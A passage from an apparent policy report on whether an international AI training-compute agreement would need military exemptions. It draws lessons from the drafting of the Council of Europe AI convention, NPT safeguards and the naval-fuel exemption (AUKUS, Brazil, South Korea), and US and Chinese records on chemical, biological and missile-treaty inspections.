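The convention's first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), already excluded AI used for purposes related to national defence. It had no such exclusion for national security, but it let governments restrict certain rights on security grounds if this was necessary and proportionate. Those rights included seeing records of a system's use and having a human review its decisions. The draft covered both public and private bodies.

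In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan questioned the defence exclusion. It doubted that anyone could sharply separate military from other applications while a system was still being designed or developed, because AI is generally dual-use. It also asked how "national defense" differed from the broader term "national security". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from January of that year, kept the defence exclusion and still had no exclusion for national security.

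By June 2023, governments were discussing a broader exemption for national security, according to a Euractiv article, *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). The next draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), still did not exclude defence or national security. It allowed exceptions to its principles on those grounds only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. This was close to what human-rights groups wanted. But the committee's chair had proposed the wording and the governments had not yet discussed it, so the draft does not show that they were ever willing to include defence. It also introduced the research exclusion and, as Stoyanova points out, removed the statement that the convention applied to both public and private bodies.

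The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained four alternative versions of a national-security exclusion. Three covered only "essential" national security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The fourth protected any measures that a party "determines are necessary" for its national security. This comes close to a self-judging clause, although the measures also had to be consistent with international law.

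The final text leaves out the words that would have let each government determine what was necessary, but it also drops "essential" and replaces "if" with the vaguer "with the understanding that". Under the three stricter versions, a government that broke international law would clearly have failed the condition for the exemption. Under the final wording, it could argue that respect for the law was an expectation rather than a condition, and that the exemption still applied.

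### Who wanted which exemption

The official record does not show which governments asked for these changes. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the negotiating documents in 2025, it replied that states' positions were not publicly accessible. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that civil-society groups could no longer take part in the drafting after the United States asked to keep countries' positions private. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaks and press reports.

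Those reports are clearest about private companies. According to Babická and Giacomin, the media named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel among the states that wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities and companies acting for them. Under the American proposal that Euractiv saw, each government could choose to extend the treaty to its companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* describes the Commission's compromise offer, which would have let governments exempt companies from certain obligations for a limited time.

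The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The final text gave them most of what they wanted, because it requires every government to address private companies but largely lets each decide how.

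Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied for the convention to explicitly exclude AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the EU AI Act. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributes the security exemptions to the Commission's wish to align the two texts.

This cannot fully explain the defence clause, which was in the first draft and follows the organisation's Statute, but it better explains the national-security clause. The December draft came less than two weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and the Explanatory Report applies the exemption "regardless of the type of entities" involved, almost the same phrase as in the Act. However, governments had already been discussing a national-security exemption in June, so the Commission may have been promoting something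 many of them already wanted.

The known threats to stay out of the convention were therefore about how it would apply to companies. No similar threat over defence seems to have become public, perhaps because the drafts gave governments little reason to make one.

### Who has signed and ratified

The convention had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Ten signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, so all five states that had threatened not to sign eventually did. Albania is the most recent signatory, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced its signing in June. China has not signed.

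A state that signs the convention does not become a party until it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three by member states. Fifteen member states have signed but not ratified.

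This pace is slow but not unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same ratification threshold, opened for signature in 2001 and entered into force in 2004.

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The other signatories don't have to make a declaration until they ratify, so the United States has not yet had to explain how it would use the flexibility it sought.

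Government representatives meet in a Conference of the Parties to consider how members are carrying out the convention, which has no international inspectors. The Council of the EU wants the Commission to respect member states' sole responsibility for national security at these meetings. According to the text on EU Monitor, the Commission should not discuss or take a position there on AI related to national security. The EU is therefore unlikely to challenge another party that uses the national-security clause too broadly.

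### Whether the exemptions brought states in

The evidence is strongest for the compromise on companies, where five governments threatened to stay out, the negotiators gave them flexibility, and all five signed. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) suggests that light oversight of the private sector may have been the most negotiators could get without losing states' support. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a wider pattern in which fewer states ratify human-rights treaties with rigid provisions.

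The effect of the security exemptions is much harder to isolate. GPPi, a research institute, lists them with the private-sector exemption among the key compromises of the negotiations, but the drafters also weakened other parts of the treaty. Stoyanova notes that they removed specific rights, such as the right to human review. Officials had also suggested a framework convention, which sets broad principles, partly because states would be more willing to join one. The United States might have signed because of any or all of these features.

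The exemptions also failed to attract every state that could have used them. Of the eleven observer states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. China's absence is less informative because it was not a negotiating state. Babická and Giacomin explain that such a state can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the consent of every party.

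Although the convention's exemptions have not changed, American policy has shifted since the United States signed under President Biden. Brookings described the next administration as rejecting binding international rules on AI. Javadi suggests in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* that future efforts at the United Nations may not produce a binding AI treaty.

A verified cap on training would require far more of governments than the convention does. Even if the convention had covered defence, joining it would not have required any government to admit foreign inspectors to a military base, so the signatures reveal little about what governments would accept in return for keeping inspectors out. The national-security clause is more informative because the negotiators chose to add it, when the Council of Europe's Statute excludes only defence. If governments wanted that exemption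 in a treaty without inspections, they would probably want it more in a treaty that included them.

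## How nuclear safeguards fared with military programmes left out

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better test than the two European texts of whether inspections remain valuable when military activity is exempt from them, because the European texts provide for no international inspectors. The treaty took effect in 1970 and relies on safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States report how much material they hold and where. Inspectors compare those reports with what they find, and use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

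Inspectors have no right to examine the weapons programmes of the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Only these five countries can claim this exemption, and they have relied on it throughout. Inspectors may also be barred from examining the fuel in a military submarine, even one belonging to a country without nuclear weapons. Any other treaty member can claim the submarine exemption, but for half a century nobody did.

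### The word "peaceful" in Article III

Article III of the treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Mayhew's *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* explains that the treaty bans these states from making nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear energy, and requires inspections only of peaceful uses. A government can therefore power a warship with uranium enriched to any level without breaking the treaty.

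This exempts the uranium in the warship from inspection, but not from the ban on bombs. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use* (2021) that the ban covers all of a country's nuclear material, but inspectors may be unable to confirm that the naval material has not gone into a weapon. He thinks the treaty's negotiators dealt with this problem inadequately, apparently because they wanted to protect classified information.

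The five recognised nuclear powers have a much wider exemption. The treaty gives that status only to countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it requires all other members to accept safeguards. Article VI obliges every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no limit on warheads that an inspector could check. According to the preamble to Britain's safeguards agreement, states without nuclear weapons have undertaken "to accept safeguards" on all their peaceful material, while the treaty's members in general have undertaken only "to co-operate in facilitating" them.

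### The American offer of 1967

During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The British government made a similar offer within days, and the other three recognised powers accepted some inspections in the 1980s.

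Each offer led to a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists facilities that inspectors may visit and the IAEA chooses among them. The American agreement, in force since 1980, excludes facilities with direct national security significance, and the US government decides which facilities those are, so the exclusion is in effect self-judging. This does less damage than it would in an arms-control treaty, because the United States breaks no rule by making weapons at an excluded site.

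In the 1990s, after inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, the IAEA drafted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. All five recognised nuclear powers have a version of it, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear policy. The American version, in force since 2009, was the first of the five to grant access on terms similar to those that states without nuclear weapons accept.

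The US protocol also contains a national-security exclusion. It does not apply where it would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations and information associated with them. On its face, this goes further than Johnson's offer, which excluded only the activities. An ordinary laboratory could be excluded because of national-security work in the building next door. The United States allows the broadest access of the five nuclear-weapon states, but it interprets the exclusion for itself.

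### Ten facilities in five countries

In 2024 the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards in the five recognised nuclear powers, according to figures that Hiroshima Prefecture takes from the agency's annual report:

| Country | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | Extra access under its Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
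| Russia | 1 storage facility | None |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
| United States | 1 storage facility | Broad, with a national-security exclusion |

Of the more than 200 working power reactors in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, only one was under safeguards. Worldwide, inspectors worked at over 1,300 facilities and other locations that year, according to the IAEA. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty and accepts inspections only at particular sites, had ten facilities under safeguards, as many as the five recognised states combined. India, also outside the treaty, had 16.

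The low number is due more to the IAEA's priorities than to governments turning inspectors away. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the agency selected three of them, spending 61 person-days there over ten visits. Britain lets the agency apply safeguards to all its nuclear material except where it invokes national security. The IAEA has little reason to use more of this access. If an inspector found plutonium missing from a French civilian plant, this would not show that France had broken the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, because the ban does not apply to France. Inspectors could do more good in a country where missing plutonium might mean a new nuclear power.

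The resulting assurance is correspondingly weak. For 75 states in 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 with an Additional Protocol, it could say this only of declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material. For the five recognised nuclear powers, it said that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". That statement would still be true if a government used its right of withdrawal to move plutonium from an inspected store to a weapons plant.

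An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would let a government open a data centre to inspectors and later move the chips to a closed military site. The inspectors could report full compliance, while other members learned nothing about how the government then used the chips.

### Whether the exemption weakened inspections elsewhere

The inspection system spread even though it left out the five nuclear arsenals. By the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear material. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and pressure from the superpowers also discouraged governments from building bombs. Still, inspectors could evidently do useful work in Germany or Japan without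 access to American weapons plants.

The most serious known violations also had little to do with exemptions. In each case, the government hid or closed off facilities it should have opened to inspectors. Hiroshima Prefecture recounts that the IAEA's board found in June 2025 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency also thinks a building in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009 and continues to enrich uranium.

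This is weaker evidence for exemptions than it first appears, because none of these states had an exempt military programme in which to hide the work. No state without nuclear weapons had yet used the submarine exemption, so they had to build secret facilities instead. The record shows that a determined government can cheat without an exemption, but not whether it would have preferred to cheat inside one.

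The exemption has also caused lasting resentment, which the voluntary offers were supposed to relieve. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, again called on the five recognised powers to accept comprehensive safeguards. Some American allies have also asked the five powers to open more facilities.

The resentment has probably made some governments less willing to accept stronger inspections. The IAEA can conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only if the country has an Additional Protocol, and 45 states with comprehensive safeguards did not have one in 2024. Brazil, which enriches uranium, is among them. It defends its refusal partly by citing a 2010 agreement that such protocols should be universal "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". Brazil also calls the decision a matter of sovereignty, and it might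 well refuse even if the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. But the unequal treatment gives it an argument that other governments find hard to answer.

The exemption did not bring every nuclear power into the Non-Proliferation Treaty promptly. France and China qualified for it from the start but did not join the treaty until 1992. India has stayed out, calling the treaty discriminatory, though its rivalry with nuclear-armed China might have kept it out anyway.

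The treaty did least to restrain the exempt programmes. By most estimates, the world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Later reductions owed much to separate treaties with their own inspections and to unilateral decisions. The IAEA came closest to a role in these reductions with the Trilateral Initiative, which never got beyond the study stage.

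### What paragraph 14 requires

The rules for submarine fuel come from a template that the IAEA uses for agreements with states without nuclear weapons, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 applies when a state wants to take material out of safeguards and put it to a military use that the treaty allows. Mayhew and Carlson describe the procedure, which works as follows:

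1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it is not breaking a promise to use this particular material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
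4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for example when used fuel goes to a civilian store.

The IAEA can negotiate over timing, procedures and reporting, but it has no right to approve or reject the military activity or to receive classified information about it. It must give its agreement "as promptly as possible".

These limits were deliberate. Mayhew recounts that the IAEA's head proposed requiring approval from the Board of Governors, the member governments that oversee the agency. The states drafting the text objected that this would let a government block a use of nuclear material that the treaty allowed, simply because it disliked that use. Under the final text, the agency's head may consult the board but does not need its approval.

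Carlson thinks the IAEA can still ask for more than the minimum. Paragraph 14 suspends "the safeguards provided for in the Agreement", which leaves room for other checks that the state accepts. The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at the state's request. The Statute also bans assisting military purposes, but Carlson sees no obstacle there because he doesn't consider an inspection to be assistance. He says the drafters worried about a loophole and wanted to keep the exemption as narrow as possible.

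Carlson therefore recommends that the IAEA identify realistic ways of diverting the fuel and design checks for them. If a state insisted on the bare minimum and the agency could show this was inadequate, the board should refuse to agree. But on Mayhew's reading, the board might never get to decide. The state's own wish to be trusted may put more pressure on it than anything in the text.

That pressure has had some effect on Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In September 2026, Britain told the board on behalf of all three countries that Australia's arrangement would come before it "for appropriate action", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). This gives other governments more of a say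 than paragraph 14 guarantees, though it doesn't promise the board a veto.

### How much uranium a submarine holds

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official and a critic of the exemption, compares this amount with what submarine programmes would use. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) describes Australia's future submarines as running on weapons-grade fuel, which is 93% to 97.3% uranium-235.

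The US Navy keeps the amount of uranium in each core secret, but unofficial estimates commonly put it at around 500 kg. At 93% enrichment, such a core would contain

500 kg × 0.93 = 465 kg of uranium-235,

or enough for about 18 bombs. The eight submarines that Australia wants would together carry enough for nearly 150 if their cores were all of that size. Rauf expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards, some of it weapons-grade.

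The exemption is probably less dangerous in Australia's case than these figures make it look. The fuel will arrive inside welded reactor units meant to last the submarine's whole life. To make a bomb, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open the reactor and chemically process intensely radioactive fuel. It has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores. A future government could reverse those promises, a possibility Rauf raises, but it would then need to build a reprocessing plant, and its British and American suppliers would have a good chance of noticing.

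A disadvantage of the sealed core is that the uranium may stay out of the IAEA's reach for around three decades, because there is no refuelling during which inspectors could routinely measure it. They would have to rely on checks before the reactor entered the submarine and after it came out, and on evidence that nobody had opened it in between.

Brazil's programme presents a different risk. Its submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which is below 20% uranium-235 and cannot make a practical bomb without further enrichment, but Brazil enriches uranium itself. The risk depends mainly on when the special rules start to apply. If they apply only once the fuel is in the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through the enrichment plant and the fuel factory. If the navy could also claim secrecy for those plants, inspectors would be unable to monitor the stages where diversion is easiest.

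The amount of nuclear material a state exempts is therefore a poor guide to the danger by itself. A small stock of uranium in a fuel factory could be a greater concern than a larger one in a submarine's welded reactor.

### Canada, Brazil, Australia and South Korea

Canada could have been the first country to use paragraph 14. In 1987 its government announced plans for ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines, but it cancelled the project in 1989, largely because of the cost, before making an arrangement with the IAEA.

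Brazil's plans are much further along. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that workers began cutting steel for the submarine in October 2023 and that Brazil is developing a prototype reactor. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which also involves Argentina and their shared inspection agency, provides for "special procedures" instead of using paragraph 14's language about not applying safeguards. Brazil says the procedures are meant to protect sensitive information about the submarine while letting the IAEA continue its work. In February 2026 Rauf wrote that Brazil's talks on the procedures had reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, but that other governments still did not clearly know what the procedures would involve.

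Australia told the IAEA in September 2021 that it planned to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. It expects American submarines from the early 2030s and intends to deliver the first one built in Australia in the early 2040s. According to Rauf, the AUKUS partners at first claimed their arrangement would set the standard for every country. After China and others objected, they said it would apply only to their own programme. Five years after Australia's announcement, its arrangement with the IAEA was still unfinished.

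South Korea formally asked to begin safeguards talks with the IAEA in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). It hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said that a solid agreement should remove any concern about proliferation, and in November he welcomed South Korea's commitment to its obligations (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026).

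South Korea may be a harder case than Australia. Its government failed to report past experiments with enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called "a matter of serious concern" in 2004. In a 2025 poll, 76% of South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons, and the foreign minister at the time said the option was not "off the table". The United States has also agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The country might therefore eventually have both submarine fuel exempt from safeguards and the technology to turn uranium or used fuel into bomb material, although this does not mean that its government intends to make such material.

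As of early December 2026, no country appears to have concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement or Brazil's equivalent. The first one will matter for other countries too. Egypt has warned that Australia's will set a precedent, and in September 2025 Cuba predicted that other countries would copy the AUKUS model. In October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had approved South Korea's nuclear-powered submarines. South Korean governments had been interested in such submarines since at least 2003, so Australia's example cannot fully explain the request, but it probably made the request easier to grant.

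The exemption is also open to governments that are less trusted. Iran has pointed out that the treaty does not prohibit countries without nuclear weapons from developing naval reactors. If Australia obtained generous terms because its allies trust it, Iran could cite nearly identical wording to demand the same terms. The IAEA could still vary the checks to suit each country's fuel and facilities, as Mayhew expects, but it would have to justify the differences on technical grounds.

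### An AI exemption for the leading powers

The exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers did not defeat the treaty's main purpose, which was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The five already had them, so nothing inside their closed facilities could add to the number of nuclear powers unless one of them secretly passed weapons or know-how to another country.

An AI agreement with a similar purpose could work with a similar exemption. Belfield's proposed chip agreement, for example, would withhold advanced chips from countries that failed to meet safety standards. If the United States and China kept their military programmes closed, inspectors could still check that other countries were not using the chips they received to develop dangerous AI. The agreement could still achieve much of its purpose, though those countries would probably resent the arrangement and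 some might refuse stronger inspections, as Brazil has done.

The same exemption would undermine an agreement meant to restrain the United States and China, because each government could move its most advanced work into an exempt programme. The relevant nuclear precedent would then be the arms race that continued among the exempt powers after 1970, rather than the reassuring record of inspections in Germany and Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

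The nuclear record is even less reassuring if, as Scher and colleagues argue, a single AI system anywhere could threaten everyone. One more American warhead after 1970 added little to the existing danger, but one military training run might create a new one.

Drafters of an AI treaty would also find it harder to decide which countries qualified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could use a nuclear test before 1967 as the criterion, so no country can join the five recognised nuclear-weapon states by testing a weapon today, but AI has no similarly clear dividing line. An AI treaty could name the United States and China, but other countries with strong AI companies might then demand the same status or hurry to build military programmes before the list closed.

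### An AI exemption for every member

If every member could exempt its armed forces, paragraph 14 would be a closer model than the voluntary offers. It requires a state to declare what material it is taking out of inspection and to keep its promise about how it will use that material, and both requirements are worth copying. The voluntary offers require less of the five recognised nuclear powers.

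Suppose a member of an AI agreement wanted to move 50,000 chips into military use. Under a version of paragraph 14, it would report the number and type of chips, promise not to use them for a training run above the cap, and agree on when inspections would resume. Inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving the site without seeing what the military did with them. Other members would at least know how many chips they could not inspect, provided they could also rule out secret deliveries.

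But exempting chips is riskier than exempting submarine fuel. Uranium has to leave the reactor before anyone can make a bomb with it, whereas chips can carry out a forbidden training run where they are, and the military may need only to load different software. The closest equivalent to a welded reactor would be the groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest, whose outside connections are too slow for several groups to train a large model together. An agreement could exempt only such groups.

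Resuming inspections would also reveal less about chips than about nuclear material. When a reactor core returns to safeguards, inspectors can try to account for the uranium that went in, allowing for what the reactor consumed. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used for years to translate documents, and by the time the chips returned, the army could have copied the model to another site. Inspectors could confirm that no chips were missing and still not know whether the state had kept its promise.

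Suppliers provide another check on paragraph 14, because a state cannot use it for material that it has promised to keep in peaceful use. South Korea's president has asked the United States for submarine fuel, and Australia's reactors will come from its two AUKUS partners, so both countries depend on governments that can set conditions. Chip exporters could likewise require that their chips stay in inspected civilian data centres. This might limit exemptions in countries that import all their advanced chips. It would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

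No country used paragraph 14 during those fifty years, so the absence of problems should not reassure anyone drafting an AI exemption. Australia's experience is more informative. After five years it had still not completed an arrangement, even though it has a good record with inspectors, will receive its reactors sealed and does not expect its first submarine until the 2030s. Armies already use AI chips, so an AI agreement would need working rules for those chips from the day it took effect.

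## Whether the United States and China would insist on exemptions

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they left their own weapons programmes outside its inspections. The United States and China would have similar influence over an AI agreement, which could achieve little without them. The bargaining case for a military exemption assumes that both would refuse to sign without one. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the two governments have never negotiated a verified limit on AI. The available evidence is how each has treated inspections of other weapons and what their officials said about AI in 2026.

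A government can object to a rule or to the inspections that enforce it. The United States has often objected to inspections, even when it had accepted the rule. China has a shorter record, and much of it concerns treaties it did not join.

### American limits on chemical inspections

The United States initially proposed stricter chemical weapons inspections than it later wanted to accept. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go anywhere at short notice. By 1991, when a treaty was close, Washington was backing a weaker version that let the host restrict access. The final Chemical Weapons Convention lets host governments manage inspectors' access but gives them no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

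The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after determining that it may threaten national security. It also prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, so a foreign laboratory could not confirm a suspicious result. Congress thus gave the United States a self-judging exemption from inspections after the convention had been negotiated. Refusing a challenge inspection would still breach the convention, but the officials who turned inspectors away would be obeying American law.

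No president appears to have used this veto. International inspectors spent years at US Army depots watching the destruction of the declared chemical stockpile, which ended in 2023. The army evidently accepted foreign inspectors on its bases when it had told them in advance what they would find. The veto matters most for surprise visits to sites that the United States has not declared, and an AI agreement would need such visits to look for hidden data centres.

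Congress might insist on an exemption even if American negotiators did not. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and often a separate law to carry it out. Negotiators could agree to open military data centres to inspection, and Congress could then exempt them. The other members would have to accept the exemption, pass similar laws or leave the agreement.

### The biological-weapons protocol

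The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for everyone, including armies, but provides no inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would add inspectors. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories, including some that worked on defences against germ weapons, and to admit visitors to a random selection of them. It would also have allowed investigations of suspected breaches.

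In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and indicated that no changes to the text would be enough. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The convention allows defensive work, so the projects may have been lawful, but a visiting inspector might have found them hard to tell from a violation.

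Mahley's argument would apply to some AI agreements. A military model trained to find flaws in software could be used for defence or attack, and an inspector might have to learn a lot about it to judge which it was for. A cap measured in FLOP would avoid much of this difficulty.

The American decision fits a wider pattern. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Of the agreements with independent verification, 17 date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. The count weights minor and major agreements equally. Still, Wan and colleagues point out that the major powers that blocked the biological protocol are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

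### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 a dispute over inspections led to an exemption for underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some cases would require on-site inspection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. These numbers, which did not come from seismologists, were in Daley's view political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

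The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Both kept testing underground for decades, and each set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it.

This is weak evidence that either superpower insisted on an exemption. Both had accepted a few inspections in principle, and the United States wanted more. They left out underground tests to save part of the agreement. An AI negotiation could likewise end in a military exemption that neither side demanded. If the United States and China agreed on a cap but not on how often inspectors could enter military data centres, they might settle for a treaty covering only civilian ones.

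### How inspectors got into missile bases

The missile treaties are the best evidence that the United States would open military sites to foreign inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START I and New START, the United States inspected Soviet and later Russian missile bases and let Soviet and Russian inspectors visit its own.

New START carefully limited inspections. The United States and Russia gave each other lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Each country could then make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the host showed them its front end so they could count the warheads. The host could put covers over the warheads that hid their design but still let the inspectors count them.

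Reciprocity made this easier to accept. A commander who disliked having Russians on a base in Montana knew that Americans could visit a Russian base on the same terms. The two arsenals were also similar in size, so neither country revealed much more than it learned.

Missiles are also easy to count, and they remain missiles between visits. A count of chips would not reveal what they had been computing.

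The treaties also did not let inspectors enter the laboratories that designed warheads or count the spare warheads in storage. In 1987 American negotiators sought the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, but they dropped the demand once the Soviet Union appeared willing to agree, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American intelligence sites and defence factories. Together with the retreat on chemical inspections, this suggests that the United States is less supportive of intrusive inspections when its own sites would be subject to them.

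A large training run creates a new capability, so it resembles the work of a weapons laboratory more than a missile in its silo. The United States has accepted inspectors on its bases under the missile treaties, but that does not show it would admit them to the places where it develops new weapons.

Daley identifies another difference. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, with each remaining vulnerable to the other. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have less reason to accept a balanced deal.

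### China's record with inspectors

China was not a party to any of the three missile treaties. In 2020, when the Trump administration invited it to join nuclear talks with Russia, Chinese officials replied that their arsenal was far smaller and that they would gladly join if the United States cut its own to China's level. In 2024, China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

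A country with a small arsenal has a particular reason for secrecy, since an enemy that knew the location of every missile might be able to destroy them all. The same concern could apply to military AI chips. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a full list of the Chinese army's chips would also show Washington how far behind the army is.

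But China has accepted inspections under other treaties. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which contains no military exemption, and it declared former weapons-production plants for inspectors to check. It also opened a few civilian nuclear facilities to inspection under a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. During the negotiations, China wanted to make these inspections harder to launch. Under the final text, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection.

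These cases suggest that China would not necessarily refuse every inspection, but would bargain over who can order one and who carries it out. In each case the inspectors work for an international body. China has never let American officers count warheads at its missile bases, so it might accept an AI agreement with an international inspectorate more readily than one modelled on New START. There are too few cases to be confident of this.

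Being behind could even make China the more willing of the two. Daley describes an agreement under which each country could keep developing AI but would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The country that was behind might welcome the warning, whereas a leader that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to provide it. Exempting military runs would defeat the agreement's purpose, since each side would most want to know about the other's secret military projects.

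### The limits of the UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The dialogue first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, informed by the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The resolution is a recent example of governments excluding military AI from a discussion of AI, but it is weak evidence of what the United States or China would demand. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and the text does not show who wanted the exclusion. The UN also holds separate meetings on military AI, which may partly explain the exclusion.

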